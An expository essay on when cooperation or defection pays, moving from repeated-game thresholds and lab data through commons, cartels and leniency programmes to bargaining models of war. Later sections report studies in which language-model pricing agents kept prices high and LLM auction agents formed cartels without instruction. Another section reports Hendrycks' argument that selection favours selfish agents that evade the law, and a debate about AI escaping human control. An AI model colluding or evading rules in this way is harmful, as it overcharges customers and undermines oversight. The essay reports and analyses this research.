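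This is a Stag Hunt. If p is the probability that B uses grim trigger, A gets 12p + 3(1 − p) on average from grim trigger and 8p + 4(1 − p) from always defecting. Grim trigger is at least as good for A as always defecting if p is 20 percent or more.

Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, finds an informal version of this argument in Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, the Foole thinks it can be reasonable to break agreements, and Hobbes replies that nobody will knowingly accept such a person into a society. Skyrms points out that this reply works only if the Foole expects to be among people who aren't fools themselves. In his example, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a δ of 0.6, grim trigger is an equilibrium, but a player gains by using it only if they think the other is at least two-thirds likely to use it too. He concludes that the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of cooperation into the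 problem of trust in a Stag Hunt, rather than solving it.

The grim-trigger condition leaves out the sucker's payoff, S, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate never expects to receive it. S matters once the player has any doubt. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski criticise standard models of cartels and informal contracts for ignoring it. Under their stricter test, called risk dominance, cooperating must be the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Comparing the two strategies' average payoffs at these odds gives the condition δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S). For the network payoffs, the threshold is 0.6.

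| Continuation weight δ | Expected rounds, without discounting | How likely B must be to use grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |

The required trust falls quickly as the interaction gets longer, because the possible gain from cooperating becomes much larger while the possible loss stays at 1 point. A cooperator who meets a defector loses that point in the first round and defects from then on.

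### What people do in repeated games

Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, to test how well these thresholds predict behaviour. In a typical experiment, two people play for money until a random draw ends their game, then each starts a new game with someone else. The table shows the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games.

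| | Game 1 | Game 7 | Game 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below the grim-trigger threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ at or above it | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| δ below the risk-dominance threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| δ at or above it | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Both thresholds affect cooperation, more so once people have some experience. Most people learn to defect below the grim-trigger threshold, but may or may not cooperate above it. When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, cooperation rates resemble those in games played only once, so the stricter risk-dominance threshold is more useful. Meeting it still doesn't guarantee cooperation. In two games with a δ of 0.875, cooperation was risk-dominant, but about 86 percent of experienced subjects cooperated in one and only about a third in the other, where the loss from being cheated was far larger.

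The best guide to whether people cooperate seems to be how much trust cooperation requires, as shown in the last column of the table for the network game. With those payoffs and a δ of 0.75, the statistical model that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to the fifteenth game gives a cooperation rate of about 64 percent. More than a third of people would therefore defect at first, although cooperating would be the better choice for anyone who thought the other player was more than 20 percent likely to cooperate. Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous one had started by cooperating.

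People miss the thresholds even when they know their partner's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), subjects played against a computer that they knew was using grim trigger, with payoffs that put the threshold at exactly 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at a δ of 0.1 to 76 percent at 0.7. This is a stronger response than in games between people, as one would expect without doubt about the partner, but subjects still made many mistakes. About half cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the computer would defect in every remaining round. Others started by cooperating and defected later, perhaps because they were trying to guess the last round.

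Dal Bó and Fréchette co-wrote the papers that supplied 73 percent of their subjects, though they report that their main results hold in other researchers' data. When cooperation can be an equilibrium, they found no robust evidence that altruism, gender or training in economics affects it. In a survey they cite, most subjects said they had mainly wanted to earn the most points in the long run. These findings make the results more relevant to players who care only about their own goals, although such players may be better or worse than people at guessing what a partner will do.

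### Hidden defections and honest mistakes

The thresholds rise when defection is hard to see. Suppose B notices a defection only with probability q, perhaps because a slow connection could have other causes. A still gains 2 points by defecting once. If B notices, A loses 2 points in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so the expected loss is q times that amount. Cooperating is better for A if the expected loss is at least 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The threshold is 0.5 if B always notices, 0.67 if B notices half of all defections, and 0.91 if B notices one in ten. At 0.91, the two agents would have to expect about 11 rounds, compared with two when B always notices. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a shorter relationship, and a longer relationship can make up for worse monitoring.

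This calculation assumes that B never mistakes cooperation for defection. Under grim trigger, a single such mistake ends cooperation for good. At δ = 0.9, two agents that never make mistakes get 30 points each. If there is a 5 percent chance in each round that a mistake sets off permanent defection, each agent can expect about 24.

More forgiving strategies lose less. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but finished only fourteenth of 50 when other researchers repeated his set-up a quarter of a century later. It also copes badly with errors, because one mistaken defection sets off a long series of retaliations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players who use it and occasionally make mistakes do no better in the long run than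 if they had chosen at random, which means 2.25 points a round on the network link. A generous version forgives some defections at random. The formula that the entry gives for how often to forgive, which is meant to be as generous as possible without rewarding stingier strategies, comes to one third for these payoffs. (The entry itself says 25 percent, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

People seem to make a similar adjustment. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues in which a computer reversed one choice in eight, and both players saw only the resulting choices. Strategies that wait before punishing or return to cooperation afterwards accounted for about 74 percent of play, up from 47 percent without errors. In *It's Payback time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues used the same data to study a strategy close to tit for tat that, unlike tit for tat, is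 sustainable in equilibrium.

Cooperation may be harder when neither player knows what the other has seen. In an experiment with only 16 subjects, the cooperation rate was 68 percent when players learned afterwards that chance had caused a bad result, and 21 percent when they didn't. But a larger study by Aoyagi and colleagues found rates of 61 percent when each player privately saw an unreliable signal and 65 percent when both saw everything, so private information doesn't have to destroy cooperation. The conditions in that study were favourable, because the signal was right 90 percent of the time and δ was 0.9.

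### Leaving for another partner

An agent that can walk away has some protection even in a single encounter. Suppose either agent can refuse to use the shared link, and both then get 2 points by other means. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent that expects its partner to defect would rather leave. Orbell and Dawes researched games of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who intend to cooperate tend to expect the same of others, so they are more willing to take part, and under some conditions they earned more than those who intended to defect.

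In a repeated game, though, the option to leave can also make defection more attractive. If the cheated partner leaves and both sides then get 2 points a round instead of 1, the minimum δ that sustains cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Defection is more attractive still if the defector can find new partners to exploit. If it can move to a new partner every round, nobody keeps records, and a share c of strangers cooperate at first, it will average 1 + 4c points a round after its first defection. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − c)). If a quarter of strangers cooperate, δ must be at least 0.67. If more than half cooperate, an agent gains more by defecting, however patient it is.

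Laboratory evidence fits this account fairly well. One study that Dal Bó and Fréchette review found that people cooperated less when they could drop a partner and continue with someone new. Reputations could restore cooperation, and objective records that followed players from game to game worked best. In another experiment, subjects met random, anonymous partners within groups of 6 or 14. They cooperated about as little as in a single encounter, even though cooperation was possible in equilibrium.

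Records help sustain cooperation because people respond to how a partner has treated others. In groups of four where everyone could see each other's past choices, 89 percent of people cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with someone else in the first round, and 62 percent cooperated with one who had defected. When they had played the first round with that partner themselves, the figures were 96 and 40 percent. Cooperation that relies on records becomes harder to maintain as the number of players grows.

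Choosing partners can also protect cooperators without punishment. Skyrms describes a model, developed with Robin Pemantle, in which hunters become more likely to return to partners with whom they did well, so stag hunters learn to hunt with each other. If hunters change partners quickly, change strategies slowly and sometimes copy whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually become stag hunters too. If they change strategies too quickly or can't choose their partners, everyone may end up hunting hare.

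### Disputes over which good outcome to choose

Demski (2020), in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, argues that many situations people see as Prisoner's Dilemmas are really different problems. Most apparent examples involve repeated meetings, reputations, enforceable contracts or some knowledge of how the other side thinks. Any of these can make cooperation an equilibrium, which turns the situation into a Stag Hunt. But there are usually several ways to cooperate, and the parties disagree about which to choose. Demski compares this to two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs. If they meet at either pub, the friend who prefers it gets 20 and the other gets 10. If each goes to their own favourite, they get 2 each.

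The same kind of dispute can arise on the network link. Suppose A announces that it will back off in only two rounds out of three, and that it will defect for ever if B doesn't back off in every round. If B gives in, A averages 3.67 points a round and B averages 2. That is unfair to B, but a patient B still prefers it to the 1 point a round it would get from permanent defection. B could make the same threat to A. If both make the threat and neither gives in, they defect for ever, although each would have preferred the other's terms.

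Demski bases this on the folk theorem, a group of results about repeated games. For the network link, it implies that sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than 1, the amount an agent can guarantee itself by always defecting. This includes 3 each, the lopsided deal, and arrangements barely better than permanent defection, which is also an equilibrium. So the theorem supports both steps of the argument for patient players who can see each other's moves.

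The theorem doesn't support the word "most", because it doesn't show how many real situations have a long enough future. At a low enough δ, permanent defection is again the only equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, are never repeated. A party that expects to become much stronger may also have little to fear from later punishment. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In the experiments, three simple strategies account for most play: always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat. Players using these strategies don't demand more than equal cooperation. Disputes over unequal deals may be more common outside the laboratory, where the parties' positions are rarely symmetric and it is less obvious what would be fair.

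One reader of Demski's essay objected that people know they will die, so backward induction should apply to all their games. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is finite but unknown. In a very long game of known length, cooperating throughout also earns nearly as much as the best reply, 300 points compared with 302.

Another reader went through five standard examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma and counted four in Demski's favour. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race seemed to be mainly about which cooperative deal to choose. The reader also counted doping in sport, but found that only the negotiations over testing rules fitted, not an athlete's decision whether to take drugs. Advertising by rival firms did not fit, partly because competition law limits what the firms can discuss. Three out of five might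 be a fairer score. One person's judgement of five examples gives Demski's claim some support, but it is too little evidence to estimate how common such disputes are.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Punishing defectors more harshly does little for two parties who both want a deal but disagree about its terms, and it leaves them worse off if they fail to agree. Demski suggests not punishing a partner for offering more than was asked, and sometimes accepting a deal slightly worse than seems fair. Parties with similar ideas of fairness then lose little, and extortionate demands rarely benefit those who make them.

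Breaking a large decision into small ones can also help. Two states can each dismantle a few weapons, check that the other has done the same, and continue. This turns a single encounter into a repeated one and limits what either side loses if the other stops. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a formal version in which players take turns removing some of their own options in a way the other can verify. The steps must be ordered so that neither player ever has a reason to stop, which isn't always possible.

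### Copies and open code in a single round

Two copies of the same program can play a single round and never meet again. If their choices always match, each gets 3 points on the network link when both cooperate and 1 point when both defect. Evidential decision theory favours cooperation because it treats a player's choice as evidence about the other's, while causal decision theory favours defection because it counts only what the choice causes.

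Philosophers know the same disagreement from Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both brings a thousand dollars more, but people who take only the closed box usually end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a Prisoner's Dilemma can have the same structure. If each player can either cooperate, which gives the other a million dollars, or defect, which gives themselves a thousand, then on the evidential view cooperation is better when the other player is more than 50.05 percent likely to make the same choice. For the network payoffs the figure was about 71 percent, so evidential reasoners don't need to be near-perfect copies if the gains from cooperation are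 large enough.

The dispute matters less when one developer writes a single rule for both copies, because the developer then causes both choices. Even on the causal view, the developer should make the copies cooperate if it wants both to do well. But if two owners run copies of the same model, each could gain by changing its own copy to defect. It is also unclear which theory a trained agent will follow. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common learning method produced behaviour closer to the causal theory, and other work on methods that lead to evidential behaviour.

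Agents that can read each other's code don't need to settle this question. One program cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Against it, an owner who submits a program that always defects gets 5 points 1 percent of the time and 1 point otherwise, which averages 1.04. An owner who submits the same cooperative program gets 3, so even a causal reasoner would choose it if it expected the other owner to do so. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate too, so two differently written programs can cooperate.

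Open code still leaves a problem of trust, though. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as are two players who always defect in a repeated game. Owners can also make unequal demands. One owner could submit a program that defects a third of the time and cooperates only with programs that accept this. If the other owner submits a program that makes the same demand, both programs defect. Each owner also has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. If an agent can show its rival a cooperative program and then run a different one, the two are playing an ordinary single-round game, where defection pays.

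## When defection pays in groups and markets

With more than two parties, a defector's gain can be large while each of the others loses too little to notice. Economists study this with the public goods game. Ten players have 1 euro each and decide separately whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and shares it equally among all ten, including those who put in nothing.

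| Who contributes | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3.00 | – |
| Nine | 2.70 | 3.70 |
| One | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Nobody | – | 1.00 |

Each euro put in the pot grows to 3 euros, which are split equally among the ten players, so the contributor gets back only 30 cents. Contributing therefore costs a player 70 cents whatever the others do, and the dominant strategy is to free ride, keeping the euro and still taking a share of the pot. If all ten free ride, each ends up with 1 euro instead of the 3 they would get if everyone contributed, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players.

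With two players, each would get back 1.50 euros for every euro they contributed, so both would contribute. The dilemma appears once there are more than three players, and in a group of 100 a contributor gets back only 3 cents per euro. This assumes that each player's share shrinks as the group grows, which isn't true of a lighthouse, because it guides each ship equally well however many others are nearby.

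### Why large groups find it harder

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups usually fail to provide shared benefits, even when every member would gain. Each member gets a small share of the benefit, nobody notices one missing contribution, and organising many people is expensive. Small groups do better, partly because one member may have enough at stake to pay for everything. If a harbour light costs 30 and is worth 40 to one shipowner and 60 to the others combined, that owner will build it alone and the others will use it for free. Olson thought large groups need compulsion or a private reward for contributors, such as insurance that a trade union offers only to its members.

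In the public goods game, free riders are harder to detect in larger groups. One free rider in a group of ten lowers everyone else's payoff from 3 euros to 2.70. In a group of 100, one free rider lowers it only to 2.97 euros, a drop that ordinary variation could easily hide.

Punishment also gets harder in larger groups. Suppose all ten players use grim trigger, so one free rider ends everyone's contributions for good. A free rider gains 0.70 once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat works once the continuation weight δ reaches 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26, which requires little patience. But the punishment hurts everyone, and a single accidental failure to contribute triggers it. If each player makes this mistake in 2 percent of rounds, two players can expect the first one after about 25 rounds, ten players after five or six, and 100 players almost immediately.

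Fining only the free riders avoids this. Any fine above 70 cents makes contributing the better choice if the authority catches every free rider. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 7 euros, which is more than any player has. Someone also has to pay for the inspectors, and a player who leaves that to the others is free riding again. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) models an outside authority that pays for each reward or punishment it hands out. Rewarding cooperators costs little when there are few of them, and the same is true of punishing defectors, so one of the paper's schemes uses whichever costs less at the time.

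Some group problems have no dominant strategy. Duong and colleagues also study the collective-risk game, a common model of climate policy, in which a group has to reach a target together. Suppose ten players have 1 euro each and can contribute 40 cents of it. If fewer than five contribute, there is a 90 percent chance that everyone loses what they have left. A player who expects exactly four others to contribute should contribute too, and keep 60 cents for certain instead of 10 cents on average. A player who expects either five others or nobody else to contribute should keep the whole euro. Players need to trust that enough others will contribute, as in a Stag Hunt, but each would rather leave the contributing to others, as in Chicken.

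### Commons that people kept

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected field evidence that groups can solve such problems themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who sent more and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. Monitoring took almost no extra effort, because a fisher assigned to a good spot would notice an intruder there.

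Ostrom found that commons that had lasted tended to share these conditions:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules fit local conditions, and users who take more also contribute more.
- Most users can help to change the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
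- The government lets users make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups that run their own affairs.

Several of these conditions address the problems in the public goods game. Boundaries limit the number of players, local monitors catch more free riders, and small first penalties keep an honest mistake from ending cooperation. Ostrom also studied commons that failed, and they met fewer of the conditions. But she chose her successful cases because they had lasted, so they show that large groups can cooperate, but not how often. The people in these cases also expected to stay, and often expected their children to use the same pasture or water, which gave them a long-term reason to cooperate.

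### When selection favours defectors

Defection can also spread without anybody choosing it, if those who earn little disappear or copy those who earn more. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) models a cooperator as someone who gives up an amount c to provide another with a benefit b. A defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. In a population that mixes at random, everyone is equally likely to receive help, so defectors always do better than cooperators. They spread until no cooperators are left, even though a population of only cooperators would do better than one of only defectors.

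Nowak gives five ways in which cooperation can survive, each with a threshold.

| What protects cooperators | Condition | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | relatedness > c/b | above 1/3 |
| Meeting again | chance of another meeting > c/b | above 1/3 |
| Reputation | chance of knowing the other's record > c/b | above 1/3 |
| Fixed network | number of neighbours < b/c | fewer than 3 |
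| Competition between groups | 1 + (group size ÷ number of groups) < b/c | group size less than twice the number of groups |

To derive the reputation rule, suppose cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and know a stranger's record with probability q. A cooperator among cooperators gives and receives help every time, which is worth b − c. A lone defector among them gets help only from those who don't know its record, which is worth b(1 − q). The cooperator does better if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

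Under this condition, cooperation persists once most agents cooperate, but it doesn't always spread when cooperators are a minority. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, cooperators earn more than defectors only if they make up more than half the population. If q rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to one in eight.

Ratings also helped in a simulation that Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent had four neighbours and learned both when to cooperate and how to rate the others. Cooperation rose and cooperators formed clusters. However, the researchers made part of each agent's reward depend on its ratings. An agent that works only for profit would care about its rating only if a bad one cost it business.

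### Copying the agents that earn most

Companies may copy AI agents that make money and drop those that don't. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this will amount to natural selection. Natural selection requires that agents differ, that new agents resemble old ones, and that some kinds spread more than others. He expects it to favour selfish agents. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes earn more.

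Such selection could be fast. Suppose 1 percent of agents defect and earn 10 percent more than the rest, and owners adjust the number of each kind in proportion to its profit. Defectors then make up half the population after about 48 rounds. That takes four years if owners review their agents monthly, and less than one year if they review them weekly.

For defection to spread in this way, though, several further conditions have to hold:

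- **Defection has to earn more under the rules that the agents face.** In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, selection favoured defection in single games but not under contracts or mediators.
- **The tendency to defect has to survive copying.** An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and the data it sees as well as on its model, so a copy in another company may behave differently.
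- **Owners have to judge each agent by its own profit.** A company whose agents mostly deal with each other would lose money by keeping the ones that exploit the rest.
- **The costs of defection have to fall on others or arrive late.** Owners will drop an agent that loses customers or attracts lawsuits if this happens before they have copied it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the comparison with wild nature. He compares AI systems to domesticated animals, because people decide which systems to keep and mostly want them to be obedient and helpful. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between breeding and open evolution, but think AI is moving towards open evolution. They point out that anyone can copy and modify an open model, and that animal breeders never selected for the intelligence that could help an animal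 escape control. Boudry replies that the people who modify open models are still breeders, however many of them there are, and that decades of selecting chess computers for skill haven't made them harder to control.

An owner who keeps whichever agent earns most, without asking how, selects for defection wherever defection is more profitable. This is true even though, as Boudry rightly says, choosing an agent for its profits isn't blind evolution. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete and central control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would stop agents from copying themselves, but it wouldn't stop owners from preferring the most profitable ones.

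### Cartels, where defection helps buyers

When a member of a cartel defects, buyers can gain more than the sellers lose. Suppose a product costs 2 euros to make, nobody buys it at 10 euros, and sales rise by 1,000 units for every euro that the price falls below that. Competition pushes the price down to 2 euros, and customers buy 8,000 units. A cartel makes the most profit, 16,000 euros, by charging 6 euros and selling 4,000 units. Buyers then lose 24,000 euros compared with competition. That is 8,000 euros more than the cartel gains, because some buyers now go without the product.

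The number of firms that can sustain a cartel depends on how patient they are. Suppose n firms sell identical products and share a monopoly profit of M in each period.

1. A firm that keeps to the agreement earns M/n in every period, which is worth M/(n(1 − δ)) in total.
2. A firm that undercuts the others by a cent takes the whole market and earns almost M once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and it earns nothing afterwards.
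3. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if M/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten, because each additional firm reduces what a member earns by cooperating but not what it can earn by defecting.

These thresholds are less demanding than they look, because a period lasts only as long as it takes the others to notice and respond. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a cartel can have at most five members if they take two years to notice secret discounts, and 11 if they take one year. If prices are public and firms can change them daily, the limit would be more than 3,000. But the formula covers only whether cheating would wreck a cartel that has already formed. No cartel that large exists, because thousands of firms would struggle to agree on a price in the first place.

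In 2006 the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of discovered cartels and found an average life of about five years. Many broke up within a year, while others lasted for decades. Cheating ended some, but new competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement to changing conditions were bigger problems. Nobody knows how long undiscovered cartels last, and the best-run cartels may be the least likely to be discovered.

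### How leniency programmes break cartels

Competition authorities deliberately create a Prisoner's Dilemma among cartel members. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to confess escapes punishment and its evidence convicts the others. Suppose two firms each face a 100 million euro fine if convicted, and the authority has a 10 percent chance of convicting them without a confession. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first.

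| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | −10 | −100 |
| **Confess** | 0 | −50 |

The table shows a firm's average result in millions of euros. Confessing is better whatever the other firm does. Without the programme, confessing would only get a firm fined, so both would stay silent.

The table leaves out the profit that a surviving cartel would make. If that profit is worth 20 million to each firm, each gets 10 million when both stay silent, which is more than a lone confessor gets. This makes the game a Stag Hunt, and each firm will stay silent if it is at least 83 percent sure that the other will too. The authority can restore the Prisoner's Dilemma by raising the risk of conviction to 30 percent, or it can make the firms distrust each other. Leniency therefore works best alongside investigations that firms fear. In 1993 the United States made immunity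 automatic for the first firm to come forward before an investigation had begun. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month, though more confessions don't prove that fewer cartels form.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices up

Pricing software can keep prices high without any agreement that a firm could confess to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed this with simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one undercut the other, a price war followed and then prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this pattern as punishment for the undercutting.

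Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and confirmed the high prices. On average, prices ended up two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They also saw the price wars, but when they stopped the learning and tested the sellers' finished strategies, these didn't work as punishment:

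- Forcing a seller to raise its price set off the same reaction as forcing it to cut, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- The best possible deviation would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by deviating.
- When they paired sellers from different training runs, the price increase above the competitive level shrank by 80 percent.

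These sellers could have profited by defecting, but they kept prices high because they had never found out how. A cleverer rival could exploit them. Customers pay too much whatever the reason, but the threat of a price war doesn't explain the high prices well.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn high prices much faster than Q-learning, and that each seller's strategy is then a best response to the other's. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any number of Q-learning sellers can keep prices high, and gives a minimum probability that they will. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), however, reviews work in which Q-learning sellers that experimented enough did not collude, and in which learned collusion broke down in new markets. It also finds little evidence that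 firms use Q-learning much for pricing.

Evidence from real markets is more limited. Research on German petrol stations found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, and that the rise took a couple of years.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices in a market without long training in it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. The agents saw all past prices and were told to maximise long-run profit, but were not told to collude. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, and profits were close to monopoly level with the prompt that didn't mention undercutting.

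The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, it set higher prices. When they paired two agents that had different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

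In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what breaks such cooperation. Their sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in a similar market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each condition. Two patient agents raised prices by 22 percent. The increase was 10 percent when one of them considered only the current period, and 7 percent when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning seller cut the increase to between 2 and 8 percent. Pairing it with a smaller language model barely changed the increase, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

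Keppo and colleagues also conclude that five sellers are too many to sustain high prices. But they measured every price increase against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so the table also gives the increase over the competitive price for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Increase over that price |
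|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even their lowest price was well above the competitive level. Having more sellers still helped customers, though less than the original figures suggest.

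How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the number of rivals. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms ended up setting prices close to cost. Language models that saw their rivals' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Prices fell towards cost when the models instead saw summaries of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost.

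Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In the simulated auction in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although nobody had told them to. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without being able to communicate.

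Leniency programmes do little to stop this kind of cooperation. Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant involved may have acted in good faith, and such a merchant has nothing to confess. Authorities could instead try to make defection more attractive, for example by limiting the sharing of price data or encouraging firms to use different algorithms, as Keppo and colleagues suggest. Swapping sellers' algorithms might help only temporarily, though. When Calvano and colleagues paired Q-learning sellers from different runs and let them go on learning, most of the extra profit disappeared at first, but some later came back.

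## When conflict pays between unequal powers

When a firm undercuts its cartel, its rivals can still retaliate. But states and armed groups can seize what the other side has, and the winner may leave nobody able to strike back. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the prospect of many years as neighbours doesn't deter either from shooting, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

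Real enemies can usually make a deal about whatever they are fighting over, but the gunslingers' game leaves out this option. Since both sides know that war is destructive, political scientists ask what keeps them from finding a deal that both prefer to fighting.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides have to divide 100 dollars. Either can start a fight, which costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars on average to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

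In general, let the stake be worth 1, let A win a war with probability p, and let each side lose c by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect p − c from war, and B can expect 1 − p − c. A prefers a peaceful share x to war if x is more than p − c, and B prefers the remaining 1 − x if x is less than p + c. Both therefore prefer any x between p − c and p + c to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is 2c, the two sides' combined loss from fighting. Because c is measured relative to the stake, it is large if the two sides have little to gain from winning.

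Unequal power shifts the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If c is 0.1 and the sides are equally strong, both prefer peace as long as A gets between 0.4 and 0.6 of the stake. If A would win 80 percent of the time, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. If each side now holds half, A would rather fight than keep that division, but B would rather hand over another 0.2 than fight. In this model, the stronger side can therefore get a larger share without a war and gains nothing by fighting one.

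Many scholars had assumed that rational states could be in a Deadlock, with no deal that both preferred to war. Fearon shows that this cannot happen if there is a true probability of victory, neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles, and the stake can be divided. He thinks few leaders have enjoyed such gambles, though Hitler may have.

The calculation also treats each state as a single player, although leaders may gain from a war that harms soldiers and citizens. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models a government that fights because victory would help it stay in office. Suppose the country has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 10 percent of the stake. Whoever governs gets 70 percent of what the country gets, and the opposition gets the rest. If the government has a 50 percent chance of staying in office after a deal and a 90 percent chance after a victory,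 it expects 53 percent of the stake from war and at most 46 percent from any deal the enemy would accept. The country as a whole would get more from the best such deal than from war.

### Secrets and bluffs

If both sides are sure they will win a fight over 100 dollars, each values fighting at 80 dollars, and no split satisfies both. But fully rational players with the same information should agree on the odds, so one side must know something the other doesn't. That side could share what it knows, but both sides have a reason to lie, because a side that seems stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal.

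Uncertainty about an opponent's costs can make it rational to risk a war. Suppose A and B are equally strong, the prize is worth 1, and war costs A 0.1. A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. B will accept demands of up to 0.6 if its cost is 0.1, and up to 0.9 if its cost is 0.4. If A demands 0.6, it gets 0.6 for certain. If A demands 0.9, it gets that half the time and otherwise fights a war worth 0.4 to it, for an average of 0.65. A therefore does better by demanding 0.9, despite the even chance of war. A can't learn B's cost by asking, because B would claim a low cost in either case.

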